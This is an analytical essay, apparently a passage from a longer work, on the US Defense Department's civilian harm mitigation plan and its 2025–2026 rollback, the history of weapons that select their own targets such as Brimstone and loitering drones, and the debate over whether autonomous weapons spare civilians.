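ISAF's methods depended on commanders who cared about them and staff who had learned them in one war. When the staff moved on, their successors in the next campaign had to relearn much of what they had known. By 2022, nine official and commissioned studies had examined how the American military dealt with civilian harm. That January, five months after the Kabul strike, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin ordered a plan to make the military's work on civilian harm permanent.

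The result was the Department of Defense's *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan* (2022), which set 11 objectives. A steering committee of senior officials would oversee the work. Regional commands would get civilian harm officers, cells to assess reports of harm, and teams to study the "civilian environment", meaning the population and the services it depends on. Red teams, which challenge a plan's assumptions, would look for mistaken identifications before a strike. A shared database would hold reports and investigations in a standard form. The Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, with about 30 staff at first and 50 to 70 later, would analyse the data and help commands apply the lessons. Department officials intended these measures for major wars as well as counterterrorism, and stated that the law of war did not require them.

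The department's Office of Inspector General (DoD OIG, 2026) counted 133 separate actions under the 11 objectives. The schedule was optimistic, with 26 actions due by the end of September 2022, about five weeks after the plan came out, and another 73 due in the following year.

The plan also had no agreed way to measure its effect. GAO reported in 2024 that the plan covered 61 of the 68 recommendations in the nine earlier studies, but that some officials did not know what would count as improvement. GAO recommended performance goals and measures, which the department rejected. Without them, officials could not show whether the policies they had issued protected anyone, and they had little evidence to offer when new leaders questioned the programme's cost.

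### What the inspector general found

The inspector general's staff collected evidence from October 2024 to September 2025 and published their findings in May 2026. They judged that by February 2025 the department had mostly completed seven of the 11 objectives and partly completed four, although their appendix, which assesses each objective, lists six as mostly complete and five as partly complete. Under their generous definition, an action was mostly complete if more than half of the organisations responsible had finished it or were expected to, and an objective was mostly complete if more than half of its actions were complete or mostly complete.

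These labels reflected real progress. The department had issued a common policy, revised its manuals on targeting and planning, hired specialists and opened the centre. The Joint Special Operations Command, which runs the most secretive American raids and strikes, had added training on cognitive bias to its mission rehearsals. The Army had reopened a school for red teams.

The hardest reforms had made less progress. One action called for standard terms to express how certain intelligence is. The Joint Staff put such terms into its manuals but did not set the level of confidence an officer needs before identifying a target. The inspector general doubted that this met the plan's intent. The Joint Staff replied that the action had never required a standard for identification. If so, the plan left a gap at the point where misidentification happens, since two commands could still use the same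 words for different degrees of doubt. Few commands had practised using their new assessment cells, and the guidance gave those cells no standard list of questions to answer.

The programme caused some of the delay itself. Fourteen or fifteen organisations reported trouble hiring qualified people, and the steering committee did not name the offices responsible for each action until December 2024, two years after its first meeting. The database was due to go into use in October 2025, but users who tested it had found it unusable.

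Then the work largely stopped. In February 2025 the Pentagon's acting policy chief and the secretary of the Army separately proposed closing the centre or cutting it sharply, and the Army also proposed scrapping the plan and the department's policy on civilian harm. In May the department asked Congress to repeal the law requiring the centre. By April 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had not announced a decision on the proposals, but organisations acted as though he had. The steering committee stopped meeting, the Army ended funding for the database and the red-team instructors, and specialists left or moved to other jobs. An official at one command said the command had shed most of its civilian harm staff and duties by March 2025.

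None of the plan's 11 objectives was fully complete by the deadline at the end of September 2025. The inspector general warned that the department might be breaking federal law. One statute requires the department to have a civilian casualty policy and oversee compliance, and another requires it to run the centre. The database alone would have supported three of the centre's nine statutory purposes.

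### The Pentagon's reply and the case for the cuts

Elbridge Colby, the under secretary for policy, denied that the department needed a plan to ensure it was following the law. In a reply dated December 2025, he argued that it had met its duty on casualty policy by appointing a senior official, and its duty to run the centre by keeping some full-time staff there. He added that the centre and the policy should reflect the priorities of the current leadership. The Joint Staff also said the department was meeting its legal obligations.

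The inspector general did not accept this, because the official must also oversee a working policy and the centre must carry out specific tasks. The report leaves both of its recommendations unresolved. Colby expected the centre review to finish by the end of January 2026 and the policy review by the end of that year.

Colby's reply contains no estimate of what the cuts would save or what risks they would create. The public case for the cuts has been broader. Hegseth has made "lethality" his priority, and in a September 2025 speech to senior officers he promised to do away with "stupid rules of engagement". The argument is that troops already have to obey the law of war, and that additional reviewers slow them down and make them hesitate. The programme's record partly supports this argument, since the programme was slow, hard to staff and unable to demonstrate results. There would also be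 less time for its methods in a war against a strong enemy than in the campaigns that led to its creation.

But much of the programme had nothing to do with rules of engagement. A database of past incidents does not delay a pilot, and a red team that catches a misidentified target helps the military as well as civilians. Officials on the Joint Staff and in the commands told the inspector general that striking the wrong target wastes munitions, and warned that the cuts would increase the risk to American troops and their missions.

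In *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*, Allam (2026) reports that current and former officials said the abandoned policies would almost certainly have reduced civilian harm over the previous year. These officials know the programme well, but nobody has tested their claim. According to the people Allam interviewed, the administration had also lowered the level of authority needed for lethal force and widened the categories of target. This would make it hard to separate the effect of losing the specialists from that of the looser rules.

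### Congress and the unreleased investigations

Some lawmakers have accused Hegseth of having "defunded, impeded" efforts to protect civilians (Rose, 2026, *Hegseth "defunded, impeded" efforts to protect civilians, lawmakers say*). Congress has also tried to obtain the investigations that any future review would need. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee voted 18 to 9 for a defence bill that would limit Hegseth's office to a quarter of its travel budget until he hands over several overdue documents (Military Times, 2026, *Senate eyes Hegseth travel cuts without probes into Iran school bombing*).

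The documents include unredacted investigations of the February 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran, and of three strikes in Yemen in April 2025, along with supporting material. AP's *Senators seek to block Hegseth travel funds until Pentagon releases report* (2026) says that investigators were believed to have finished the Minab report in May but Congress had not received it. The Yemen strikes appear to be the three that the Pentagon acknowledged in August.

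Copp and Robertson report in *Senate targets Hegseth’s travel in standoff over apparent Iran school attack* that an early House version would have withheld only 25 per cent of the travel money. They also report that a similar House proposal became law in 2025, though it was unclear how close Hegseth had come to the spending limit.

The House passed its defence bill in July 2026. Senate Democrats blocked their chamber's bill the same month in protest at the war with Iran, according to War on the Rocks' *The Next Congress Needs to Reclaim Its Oversight*. That protest helped delay the investigations they wanted. Staff from both chambers began working on a compromise in September. By mid-November, after Democrats had won control of both chambers for the next Congress, the committees' leaders were preparing to negotiate the remaining points, and a vote before December was unlikely, according to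 Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026). The travel limit was not yet law. If it passes, the Pentagon will have to give the investigations to the armed services committees, but the public may still not see them.

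## How weapons came to find and select targets

Over the same decades that directives and reviews changed the circumstances in which crews could use their weapons, engineers changed how much of an attack a person has to carry out. Some weapons still need someone to keep the target marked until impact. Others search an area and select a vehicle after the aircraft that launched them has turned back. As weapons do more of this work, a person confirms less about the target, and does so earlier.

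### From a laser spot to a search area

With a laser-guided weapon, the person holding the laser spot on the target can keep checking the target until just before impact. If a child runs into the street, there may be time to move the spot to empty ground.

With satellite guidance, the last thing a person confirms is a set of coordinates, sometimes hours before the crew releases the bomb. The building will probably still be there when the bomb arrives, but the people inside may be different. Coordinates are also little use against a lorry that drives away, and jamming the satellite signal can make the bomb less accurate.

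A lock-on seeker is a sensor in a weapon's nose that lets it hit a moving target, such as a lorry. A person picks out an object, and the seeker follows its heat, image or radar echo. The heat-seeking AIM-9 air-to-air missile first saw combat in 1958, according to CNAS (2021), a Washington think tank. Lock-on also protects the crew, who can turn away once they have fired. The person has confirmed the object but not where it will be at impact. In the 30 seconds that a missile might take to arrive, a lorry travelling at 50 kilometres an hour covers about 400 metres, and the missile follows it even if it enters a market.

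Other seekers search an area for a class of object, such as tanks. A person confirms only that the area probably contains tanks and that the weapon is unlikely to mistake civilian vehicles for them, but does not choose the individual vehicle. In an American version that CNAS describes, a guided carrier releases smaller munitions over a group of targets that an operator has selected, and each munition then selects its own target. If the tanks have left and farmers' tractors have taken their place, whether the weapon attacks the tractors depends on how well it can distinguish them from tanks.

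### Brimstone's Cold War design

Brimstone, a British missile weighing about 50 kilograms, originally searched for its own targets and later gained a laser mode that kept a person involved. The Royal Air Force wanted it to replace the BL755, a cluster bomb in service since 1973, which crews had to drop close to Soviet anti-aircraft guns. RAF analysts expected Soviet-led forces to heavily outnumber NATO's. They also expected the war to be too short to train new crews or build new aircraft, so each crew had to survive to fly again.

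The 1992 specification called for a completely autonomous weapon that worked by day or night in any weather. Brimstone beat four other bids in 1996. According to a history of the missile on the British website Think Defence, it was chosen because it gave aircraft and crews a better chance of survival. Rival designs that scattered small munitions could also destroy tanks, but not from the ranges and heights that Brimstone allowed.

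*The Royal Air Force's New Precision Strike Weapon*, by RAF squadron leader Jim Mulholland (2006), describes a missile that searches for its own targets. Before launch, the crew enters the target's position, a mode of attack and three distances, which set where the missile starts searching, stops searching and destroys itself. The first distance lets the missile pass over friendly troops without looking for targets. In the search area, it scans the ground with a radar whose wavelength, about three millimetres, is short enough to form a detailed image. Software compares the echoes with a stored library of targets and rejects any that don't match. When crews fire several missiles at a column of vehicles, each missile takes a different vehicle according to the order of release.

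The distances are a form of human control because they limit where the missile can attack. But they protect civilians only if the crew knows what else is inside the search area.

Mulholland's list of requirements covers low workload for the crew, fire-and-forget operation (the crew does nothing more after launch), several kills in one pass and use in all weathers. "Low collateral" appears separately, among the qualities the RAF wanted from a new weapon, and the briefing does not mention civilians. Mulholland also quotes Air Chief Marshal Jock Stirrup's recollection that destroying one Soviet tank would once have taken 21 Jaguar bombers, whereas one aircraft with Brimstone could destroy a dozen tanks.

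In the RAF's 2005 evaluation trials, 21 of 22 missiles hit. Think Defence lists the targets at one set of trials that year as tanks, self-propelled guns and armoured personnel carriers. A high hit rate against such targets shows that the missile can find a tank, but not whether it would also hit a tractor.

### The laser version

The RAF then fought in Iraq and Afghanistan against insurgents who had no tanks and lived among civilians. The trade magazine FlightGlobal reported in June 2008 that Brimstone's radar seeker and fire-and-forget operation had made it difficult for planners to use since it entered service.

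The RAF had issued an urgent requirement for a different weapon in 2007. According to the aviation writer Jon Lake, in *Brimstone proves a sure-fire success*, the weapon had to do little collateral damage, keep a "man-in-the-loop" and hit both fixed and fast-moving targets, even under restrictive rules of engagement. Think Defence gives the same reasons and adds that British forces lacked a small guided weapon for buildings and other unarmoured targets, because the available missile, the American Maverick, had a very large warhead.

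Brimstone's makers offered the Ministry of Defence a laser-guided version of the missile in 2000, but the ministry did not take it up. Engineers later fitted existing missiles with a seeker that combined laser and radar. The new version cost about £10 million to develop, compared with £370 million for the original missile, and flew its first operational sortie over Iraq in December 2008.

Crews can guide the Brimstone missile by laser, radar or both. In the combined mode, a person selects a vehicle by marking it with the laser, and the missile matches the reflection to a radar track. The missile then uses the radar to follow the vehicle to impact, as Al Defaiya's *MBDA's Brimstone Missile Hits Very Fast Targets* (2013) describes from test firings. The radar allows the missile to keep following the vehicle if it swerves.

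Several trade sources and the manufacturer, MBDA, link this change to rules of engagement. MBDA's sales sheet *Brimstone* (2018) advertises "Operator-In-The-Loop capability to meet restrictive rules of engagement". Unmanned Systems Technology's *Lethal autonomous weapons* (2016) reports that in the later campaign in Iraq and Syria, the rules required crews to identify the target visually and lock on before launch, which ruled out the self-searching mode. The magazine attributes this caution to insurgents who hid among civilians and could exploit any mistake for propaganda.

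FlightGlobal explained that a person in the loop would reduce targeting errors and collateral damage, but the ministry's own statements were vaguer. It told the magazine that the upgrade would make existing weapons "more suitable for the environment they're operating in", and the head of the RAF, Sir Glenn Torpy, spoke of "more capability" against current targets. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Preventing civilian casualties and coordinating strike action* (2015) does name the risk of civilian injury as a factor in choosing weapons, and it praises Brimstone's small warhead. That explains why a crew might prefer Brimstone to a bigger bomb, but not why the missile needed a laser.

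The RAF would have needed the laser for many targets even with no civilians nearby, because the original software looked for armoured vehicles and was little use against a compound or a man with a rifle. James Heeps, who flew on the first operational sortie, was pleased that his Tornado could at last engage any likely target, including people, buildings and fast-moving vehicles.

Concern for civilians, acting through rules of engagement, probably helped to keep Brimstone's self-searching mode out of use in Afghanistan and moved the missile towards more human control. The alternative explanation, a need to hit more kinds of target, does not account for a rule that someone must identify each target and lock on before launch. The link to the rules of engagement is well supported for one that rests on trade reporting and a sales sheet, but an official British document stating the reason would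 make it much firmer.

### The search mode returns

The laser version of Brimstone kept the radar-only mode, so only the rules restricted its use. On 15 September 2011, during NATO's air campaign in Libya, the crews of two British Tornados fired about two dozen radar-guided Brimstones in salvoes at a large concentration of government armoured vehicles near the town of Sebha. The UK Ministry of Defence's *RAF conducts precision strikes over Libya*, published the next day, confirms that crews in Libya and Afghanistan had until then fired Brimstone singly, with laser guidance.

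The ministry reported seven or eight vehicles on fire and thought the missiles had probably destroyed or badly damaged others. The results of most of the missiles are therefore unclear. Several may have hit the same vehicle, and some may have found no target and self-destructed. The announcement does not mention rules of engagement or describe what else was in the search area, but the choice of target fits the missile's original purpose. NATO had already located a mass of armour, so the crews knew much more about what the missiles would find than they would have over an Afghan town.

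Britain later supplied Brimstone to Ukraine. In RUSI's *Ukraine drone warfare reignites the race for killer robots*, Justin Bronk, an air power specialist at the London institute, called it the nearest thing to a fully autonomous weapon in that war. He meant the first version, which experts believe Britain sent and which can search for vehicles in an area its operators assign. Bronk also said the missiles communicate to avoid choosing the same target, but Mulholland's briefing describes a simpler method based on the order of release and lists a data link only as a future improvement. Bronk's comments describe what the missile can do and do not establish how often Ukrainian crews have let it search.

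A British defence minister, James Cartlidge, nevertheless told Parliament in 2023 that the country "does not possess fully autonomous weapon systems", as Forces News reported. Whether Brimstone counts as one depends on the definition. Barrie, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Armed uninhabited aerial vehicles and the challenges of autonomy*, reserve the term "lethal autonomous weapon" for a machine that can carry out a complex mission alone and abort an attack if civilian casualties would be disproportionate. Brimstone falls far short of that definition. Under the American wording, the answer depends on whether a crew that sets the missile's search area has selected a "specific target group". A crew attacking a known column arguably has, but the claim is much weaker if the crew sends missiles to look for any tanks in the area.

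### LOCAAS, StormBreaker and loitering munitions

The American Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System, or LOCAAS, was a small powered munition that searched a wide area for mobile targets with a laser radar. One of its planned roles was defence against battlefield missiles. Aircraft hunting Iraqi Scud launchers in 1991 had no confirmed success in that role. As with Brimstone, its developers later worked on giving a person more control. In a test reported by Air & Space Forces Magazine, LOCAAS flew more than 40 nautical miles in 15 minutes, searching for targets and reporting what it found, with an operator in the loop.

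Military Periscope's *Low Cost Autonomous Attack System (LOCAAS)* records that the United States cancelled the programme. The cancellation alone does not show that commanders distrusted a munition that chose its own targets, because air forces also cancel weapons that cost too much or perform badly.

StormBreaker, an American glide bomb now in service, has a seeker that combines radar, infrared imaging and laser guidance, so it can follow a moving vehicle through cloud from a long way off. It also has a two-way radio link, through which people can update the target's position or call off the attack while the bomb is in flight. The bomb was designed mainly to cope with bad weather, long distances and moving targets, but the link also lets people change their minds after launch, which most earlier fire-and-forget weapons did not. They can do so only if someone is still watching the target with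 another sensor and jamming has not cut the link.

Loitering munitions stay in the air over an area until they or their operators find a target, then dive into it. In the 2020 war between Azerbaijan and Armenia, both sides made little use of crewed aircraft, partly because of the other's anti-aircraft missiles. Azerbaijan instead sent armed drones and loitering munitions against Armenia's air defences, and Armenia reportedly lost 60 anti-aircraft missile systems in the first two weeks. Barrie and colleagues give military reasons for relying on drones, including crew safety and a shortage of aircraft, but do not list sparing civilians among them.

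How much an operator confirms about a target depends on the weapon's sensor. The Israeli Harop, which Azerbaijan owned, can fly for nine hours and has cameras and a receiver that homes on radar signals. An operator using the cameras may be able to check a target late in the attack, and can wait for people to move away. An operator who relies on radar homing may confirm only that enemy radars are likely to be in the area. A radar signal is easier to recognise than a camouflaged tank, but it does not show who is standing beside the transmitter. During a long flight, what the operator knew about the area at launch also becomes less reliable unless someone keeps watching.

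### When the link is lost in Ukraine

Many small attack drones in the Russo-Ukrainian war depend on a radio link that carries video to the operator and commands back to the drone. Jamming or a low hill can cut that link just as the drone nears its target. With terminal guidance, the operator marks the target on the screen, and software tracks it between video frames and steers the drone over the last stretch.

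A drone's operator usually confirms the marked object for the last time only seconds before impact. Less can change in those seconds than during a missile's flight to a distant search area, but the software may start tracking a similar shape nearby. If someone steps out of a doorway after the link is lost, nobody can call off the attack.

Jamming is the main reason for this step towards greater autonomy. Both armies also counter jamming with drones that trail a thin optical fibre, which radio jamming cannot affect. The fibre adds weight and can snag or break, but it keeps the operator in control until impact.

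Ukrainian manufacturers cite protecting civilians as a reason to limit autonomy. Ihor Matviyuk, the director of the drone company Aero Center, told Military Times in March 2026 that an operator always commands the final strike, "to prevent civilians from getting under the blow". Every other Ukrainian drone company that spoke to the newspaper also said that it left the final decision to a person. These are manufacturers' accounts of their products and do not show how frontline units use them.

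Matviyuk was also cautious for a practical reason. He said that automatic targeting picks up fewer than half of the targets because the rest are camouflaged. For now, poor recognition and concern for civilians are both reasons to keep the operator. If recognition improves, only concern for civilians will remain, and his company is already working to reduce the operator's role. He expects automatic targeting to work best in massed offensives, where vehicles are in the open. Brimstone's designers had a similar situation in mind.

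There is less evidence about Russian drones, and it often comes from Ukraine, Russia's enemy. In 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence said that the onboard computer of the V2U, a Russian attack drone, could search for and select targets without an operator. Even if that is right, it does not show how often the drone chose a target by itself or how often it chose correctly.

### Cost and numbers

Crew safety explains much of the move from weapons guided by a laser spot to missiles that crews can fire and leave, but it explains much less about recent drones, whose operators are already far from the target. As DSIAC's *Attritable Unmanned Aircraft Systems Conceptualization and Key Players* (2024) notes, uncrewed aircraft remove the risk to the aviator, and some are now cheap enough for forces to accept losing them. The reasons for also reducing the operator's role are jamming, speed and the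 number of drones each person has to manage.

The American LUCAS is a low-cost drone that dives into its target. Its developers want what they call affordable mass, meaning large numbers at a low price, according to Martin Chomsky in *Shield AI selected to integrate Hivemind autonomy software into LUCAS*. The Pentagon has chosen software that will let the drones work together as a swarm. Hypothetically, 200 drones would need 200 operators if one person had to fly each, but only ten if one person could direct 20. Each drone would then get a twentieth of an operator's attention, leaving less time to check each target. Operators also have less time per target when software proposes more targets.

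The need for speed is a stronger argument for autonomous weapons in defence than in attack. In the House of Lords Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023), the engineer Hugh Durrant-Whyte called modern missile systems "almost necessarily autonomous" and said that nobody could stay in the loop against hypersonic missiles. Lord Sedwill, a former British national security adviser who sits on the board of the arms company BAE Systems, agreed that defensive systems might have to act alone, but he wanted "much closer human control" over offensive weapons. A ship's crew may have only seconds to respond to an incoming missile, while planners who intend to bomb a house often have hours to check who is inside.

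## The argument that autonomous weapons spare civilians

Air forces have adopted autonomy mostly for military reasons, such as protecting crews and coping with jamming. Some engineers, philosophers and governments add a humanitarian reason: machines that select targets could kill fewer civilians than people do. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Many civilians die because people misidentify a target or decide in a hurry.
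2. Machines can take in more information than people, and they do not have to fire to protect themselves.
3. Armed forces would use these machines under the same rules that people follow now.
4. Civilian deaths would therefore fall.
5. States may therefore use autonomous weapons, and may even have a duty to do so.

### The main versions

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, worked out the most detailed engineering version of this argument in the late 2000s. He expected machines to obey the laws of war better than soldiers do, though not perfectly, because they would feel no fear, anger or desire for revenge. He cited a US Army survey of troops in Iraq in 2006, in which fewer than half agreed that they should treat all non-combatants with dignity and respect.

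Arkin designed a program called the ethical governor, which sits between the software that proposes an attack and the weapon that carries it out. The governor forbids firing by default. It first checks the proposed attack against prohibitions drawn from the laws of war, and a single violation blocks the attack. It then looks for an order that requires the robot to attack this target. If it finds one, it estimates the civilian harm from different weapons and aim points and picks the least harmful option that would still work. If every option would do too much harm, it holds fire.

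In one simulation, based on an incident in Afghanistan, a drone found Taliban fighters gathered in a cemetery, and the governor blocked the attack because of the location. But the simulation had supplied the labels "fighter" and "cemetery". The governor applies rules to such labels without checking them, so if the recognition software labels a farmer as a fighter, the governor can apply every rule correctly and still allow the drone to kill him. Arkin proposed these robots for narrow tasks alongside soldiers, and in 2013 he supported a moratorium until the technology could meet international standards.

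Bradley Strawser, a philosopher at the US Naval Postgraduate School, began his argument for drones with the safety of soldiers. His 2010 "principle of unnecessary risk", as described in *Killing from a Safe Distance* (Olsthoorn, 2022), holds that anyone who orders another person to pursue a good aim must not expose that person to potentially lethal risk if a safer method would work equally well. Strawser concluded that a military fighting justly has a duty to use remotely piloted drones. *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022), published on the American Philosophical Association's blog, uses the same principle to defend autonomous weapons.

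The principle applies only if other things are equal, and it rules out methods that are unjust or make the world worse. Anyone using it must first establish that civilians would be no worse off, so it cannot show that autonomous weapons spare civilians. It also gives little reason to replace a remotely piloted drone with an autonomous one, since the pilot is already far from the fighting. It gives more reason to replace a soldier at a checkpoint with a robot.

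The United States' *Humanitarian benefits of emerging technologies* (2018), a working paper for UN talks in Geneva on lethal autonomous weapons, lists five possible benefits. Munitions could destroy or disarm themselves if they miss. Software could find civilians in hours of drone video, and could predict a weapon's effects more quickly. More accurate targeting could allow smaller warheads. Robots could reduce the need for troops to fire at once in self-defence, for example by scouting ahead of a patrol. The United States urged other governments to encourage such innovation instead of trying to "stigmatize or ban" it. In *Agenda item 5(d)* (2020), it proposed that the talks start cataloguing examples.

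Most of these benefits do not require a weapon to select its own target. The American examples of weapons that do this include guns that shoot down incoming mortar shells and the CBU-105, a cluster bomb whose submunitions detect and attack individual armoured vehicles. The guns pose little danger to civilians, and the CBU-105 should endanger fewer people than a bomb that scatters its submunitions blindly. But after Saudi-led air strikes in Yemen in 2015, Human Rights Watch found CBU-105 submunitions that had failed to explode or destroy themselves. The paper makes a reasonable case for sensors and software but offers little evidence that machines should select human targets.

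Lewis and Ilachinski (2022), in *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm*, started from civilian harm reviews. They work at CNA, an American research organisation whose analysts had by then studied about 2,000 incidents. They sorted the causes of harm and looked for tasks narrow enough for AI. They suggested four to start with:

- alerting the crew when someone enters the target area
- comparing new images with those used for the collateral damage estimate, and flagging changes such as extra cars outside a house
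- warning that the vehicle under surveillance is no longer the one the crew began following
- recognising a red cross or red crescent that the crew has missed

Australian forces had already tried symbol recognition in field experiments. All four tools warn people about possible mistakes, and none selects a target. Lewis and Ilachinski did not measure how often the tools would fail or how many lives they would save, and they call their study a first step.

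### What incident data say about causes

The claim that misidentification kills many civilians is well supported, at least for American and allied operations. Lewis and Ilachinski report that in about half of incidents the people targeted turned out to be civilians, although commanders in Afghanistan had assumed that civilians usually died because they were near a real target. Sometimes soldiers had misread how people looked or behaved, and sometimes they had attached correct information about an enemy to the wrong person or vehicle. When the target was real, the attackers had usually not expected to harm civilians, often because people had moved into the area unnoticed. The study covers accidental harm, and better recognition would not restrain an attacker who intends to hit civilians.

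Haste also contributes to civilian harm. Some strikes in Afghanistan began in self-defence but continued after the danger had passed, without the approval that an offensive strike would have needed. But the crews behind the 2021 Kabul strike had plenty of time and video and still misinterpreted what they saw.

Lewis and Ilachinski suggest that AI might still have helped in Kabul. An alert could have drawn attention to people entering the courtyard. Software that mapped civilian routines might also have given more weight to the car's stop at an aid group's office, because analysts had a process for linking a car to suspicious places but none for linking it to innocent ones. These remedies are sensible, but Lewis and Ilachinski chose them after learning what had gone wrong. A fair test would run the same tools on many strikes, including correct ones, and count the false alarms.

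### Whether machines can recognise civilians

Noel Sharkey, a British roboticist and a leading opponent of autonomous weapons, objected that no robot or AI system had the sensing needed to tell combatants from civilians (Sharkey 2009). That objection has weakened as software has got better at detecting people and vehicles in video. He also argued that nobody had a definition of "civilian" that a programmer could turn into code, and this remains a serious problem.

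Additional Protocol I defines civilians as people who do not belong to the armed forces or similar groups. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting, which depends on what they are doing and how it is connected to the conflict. A soldier who surrenders or is too badly wounded to fight gains protection, even though he still wears his uniform. Appearance is therefore good evidence that an object is a tank, weaker evidence that a person in uniform is a lawful target, and often poor evidence of whether someone in ordinary clothes is one.

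Two of Lewis and Ilachinski's examples show where better sensors would and would not help. A helicopter crew saw two people digging in a road that troops often used and suspected that they were planting a bomb. The crew moved to get another view and saw that the two people were children. A better camera might have shown this sooner. At checkpoints, soldiers fired on drivers who did not slow down. Many drivers had not noticed the warnings through the dust, and some took a green warning laser as a signal to go. A sharper image of the car would not have shown what its driver understood. Software trained on the soldiers' decisions would learn to treat a confused driver as an attacker.

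### Whether machines can afford to wait

Not having to protect itself is most plausibly an advantage for a robot on the ground. An army can let a car drive right up to a robot at a checkpoint, and if the driver is a bomber, the army loses a machine. Some critics use the same point to argue against lethal robots. If an army can accept losing the robot, they argue, it can also have the robot block the road or try to disable the car, so there is less need for the robot to kill.

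Fear for oneself explains much less of the civilian harm in air strikes. The drone crews in Kabul and Uruzgan were in no physical danger. They were trying to protect the airport or troops on the ground, and an autonomous drone with the same task would have just as little time to decide. A loitering munition also has to attack or give up before its fuel runs out.

A remotely controlled robot offers the same protection as an autonomous one, provided its radio link works. Autonomous machines are therefore better compared with an operator who is out of danger and has the same sensors, along with software that warns of civilians. Arkin compared them mainly with frightened or angry soldiers.

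### Whether the rules would stay the same

A drone may harm fewer civilians than a crewed aircraft on the same mission, but Olsthoorn accepts the critics' point that governments also use drones where they would not send crewed aircraft, such as Pakistan and Yemen. In such cases, the alternative to a drone strike may be no strike. In *The New Way of War* (2016), the law professor Oren Gross cites a count in which American drone strikes in Pakistan rose from 36 in 2008 to 122 in 2010, then fell to 27 in 2013. The fall shows that owning drones does not force a government to keep using them at the same rate.

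The philosopher Jeff McMahan (2012) writes in *Foreword to Killing by Remote Control* that remote weapons appeal to democratic leaders who want to fight but whose citizens will not accept the losses. Sharkey (2012) similarly predicted that commanders would probably use armed robots whenever doing so kept soldiers out of danger. But his own example shows that commanders can also be cautious. The US Army sent three armed ground robots to Iraq in 2007 but apparently never used them in action. One official explained that a gun had moved when it should not have.

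A military can also loosen its rules during a war. Lauren Spink of the Center for Civilians in Conflict pointed to a Washington Post investigation of Israel's war in Gaza. As Air & Space Forces Magazine summarises it, Israeli forces used AI to keep finding targets after they had exhausted their pre-war list, and reportedly raised the number of civilian deaths they would accept for a high-level Hamas member from one to 15. The Israeli military says that analysts make the final decisions and comply with the law. The report suggests that a force can adopt new targeting software and loosen its limits in the same war, but it does not show that the software caused the change. If the force also carries out more strikes, total civilian deaths can rise even if each strike becomes safer.

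### Dignity and responsibility

Some opponents would object to autonomous weapons even if the weapons made fewer mistakes than people. The political scientist Michael Horowitz, in *The Ethics & Morality of Robotic Warfare*, separates how well the weapons work from whether they are inherently wrong. Better performance could address Sharkey's doubts about sensors, but not the objection that a machine should never select a person to kill.

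Peter Asaro, an American philosopher of technology, argued in 2012 that people have a duty not to delegate the decision to kill to a machine. He compared the decision to a criminal trial, where he thought even a very accurate program should not sentence a defendant, because justice requires a person who can weigh the case and understand what the sentence means. In his view, killing someone without such a judgement is arbitrary.

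In *Ethics and Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2018), the International Committee of the Red Cross also argued on ethical grounds that people must keep control over weapons and the use of force. In 2021 it recommended banning autonomous weapons that target people or have effects users cannot adequately predict, and restricting the rest.

Human Rights Watch relies partly on the Martens Clause, a provision in treaties on the laws of war since 1899. The clause protects people under "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience" in cases that no treaty covers. By July 2018, 26 states supported a pre-emptive ban, and governments often cited the clause.

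Public revulsion is an uncertain guide because it sometimes fades. Gross notes that the medieval Church condemned the use of archers and slingers against Christians. But revulsion at poison gas has lasted for more than a century, so the feeling is not always just fear of something new.

A common reply to the dignity argument is that an artillery shell does not consider its victims as individuals either. Opponents of autonomous weapons can answer that a person still decided to fire the shell at that place. In *Robots and respect*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow defends the view that autonomous weapons fail to respect the enemy's humanity, but he concedes that the strongest version of his argument works only if the robot itself does the killing. If the robot is merely the means by which a commander kills, the objection depends on social conventions about what counts as respect. A commander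 who sends a missile against a known tank column is clearly using a tool, but this is harder to say of one who sends a machine to search a city for days.

In 2007, Sparrow raised the different problem of who is to blame when an autonomous weapon kills unlawfully. The programmer may have warned that the machine could make mistakes, the commander could not have predicted the particular mistake, and punishing the machine makes no sense. He argued that it is wrong to use the weapon if nobody can fairly be held responsible for such killings. Simpson and Müller reply in *Just War and Robots’ Killings* (2015) that it matters more whether the weapon distributes risk fairly, and they believe that some autonomous weapons would. Similarly, a bridge can collapse even though its designers met a proper safety standard, and society still holds people responsible for setting and meeting that standard.

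This is a good answer if there is a standard and someone tests weapons against it, but it is less reassuring if a military keeps its error rates secret or never measures them. Blog of the APA quotes the view that responsibility belongs to the whole system and not only to its machine parts. When responsibility belongs to a whole system, it can easily happen that nobody answers for a death, though this also happens without autonomy, as it did after the Kabul strike.

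In 2018 CNA recommended that the UN talks focus on reducing mistaken attacks rather than on human control. This makes sense if human control matters only because it prevents mistakes, but it doesn't address Asaro's main objection, which is that human control matters for other reasons too.

### Whether the law could require precise weapons or AI

Additional Protocol I requires all feasible precautions in the choice of weapons. Since the 1991 Gulf War, lawyers have debated whether this creates a duty to use guided weapons when they are available, for example when a commander with both guided and unguided bombs must bomb a building in a crowded district. Gross reports that most have found no general duty. No treaty contains one, and a customary rule would require consistent practice by states that believed the law demanded it. Stuart Belt disagreed, arguing after the Kosovo war that such a customary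 rule was emerging for urban areas.

The two sides disagree less than this suggests. If a guided bomb is available, would do the same job and would clearly harm fewer civilians, a commander who picks an unguided one will struggle to show that she took feasible precautions, even if no separate rule requires the guided one. But guided weapons are not always safer. Where dust or glass scatters the laser beam that guides a Hellfire missile, a helicopter's unguided cannon may be more accurate.

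Cost makes a general duty to use precise weapons harder to defend. If the duty applied to every state, poorer states might be unable to defend themselves lawfully, but if it applied only to rich states, the law would no longer bind both sides equally. Gross thinks governments are unlikely to write either rule into a treaty. He argues instead for interpreting existing rules in light of what each state can do, and on that basis he defends a duty to use drones. A state could avoid a duty tied to possession by not buying the weapons, and Gross also asks whether states should have to develop and procure them.

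Margulies makes a similar case for AI, based on the separate legal duty to take "constant care" to spare civilians. Most analysts apply this duty to individual planners, but some preventable failures, such as blurry video caused by poor logistics, are not the planner's fault. To close this gap, Margulies argues that the duty also binds the state, which must make systematic efforts to reduce harm, including giving its forces access to better video and AI. He regards this as existing law, though he describes the standard as relaxed and dependent on a state's resources.

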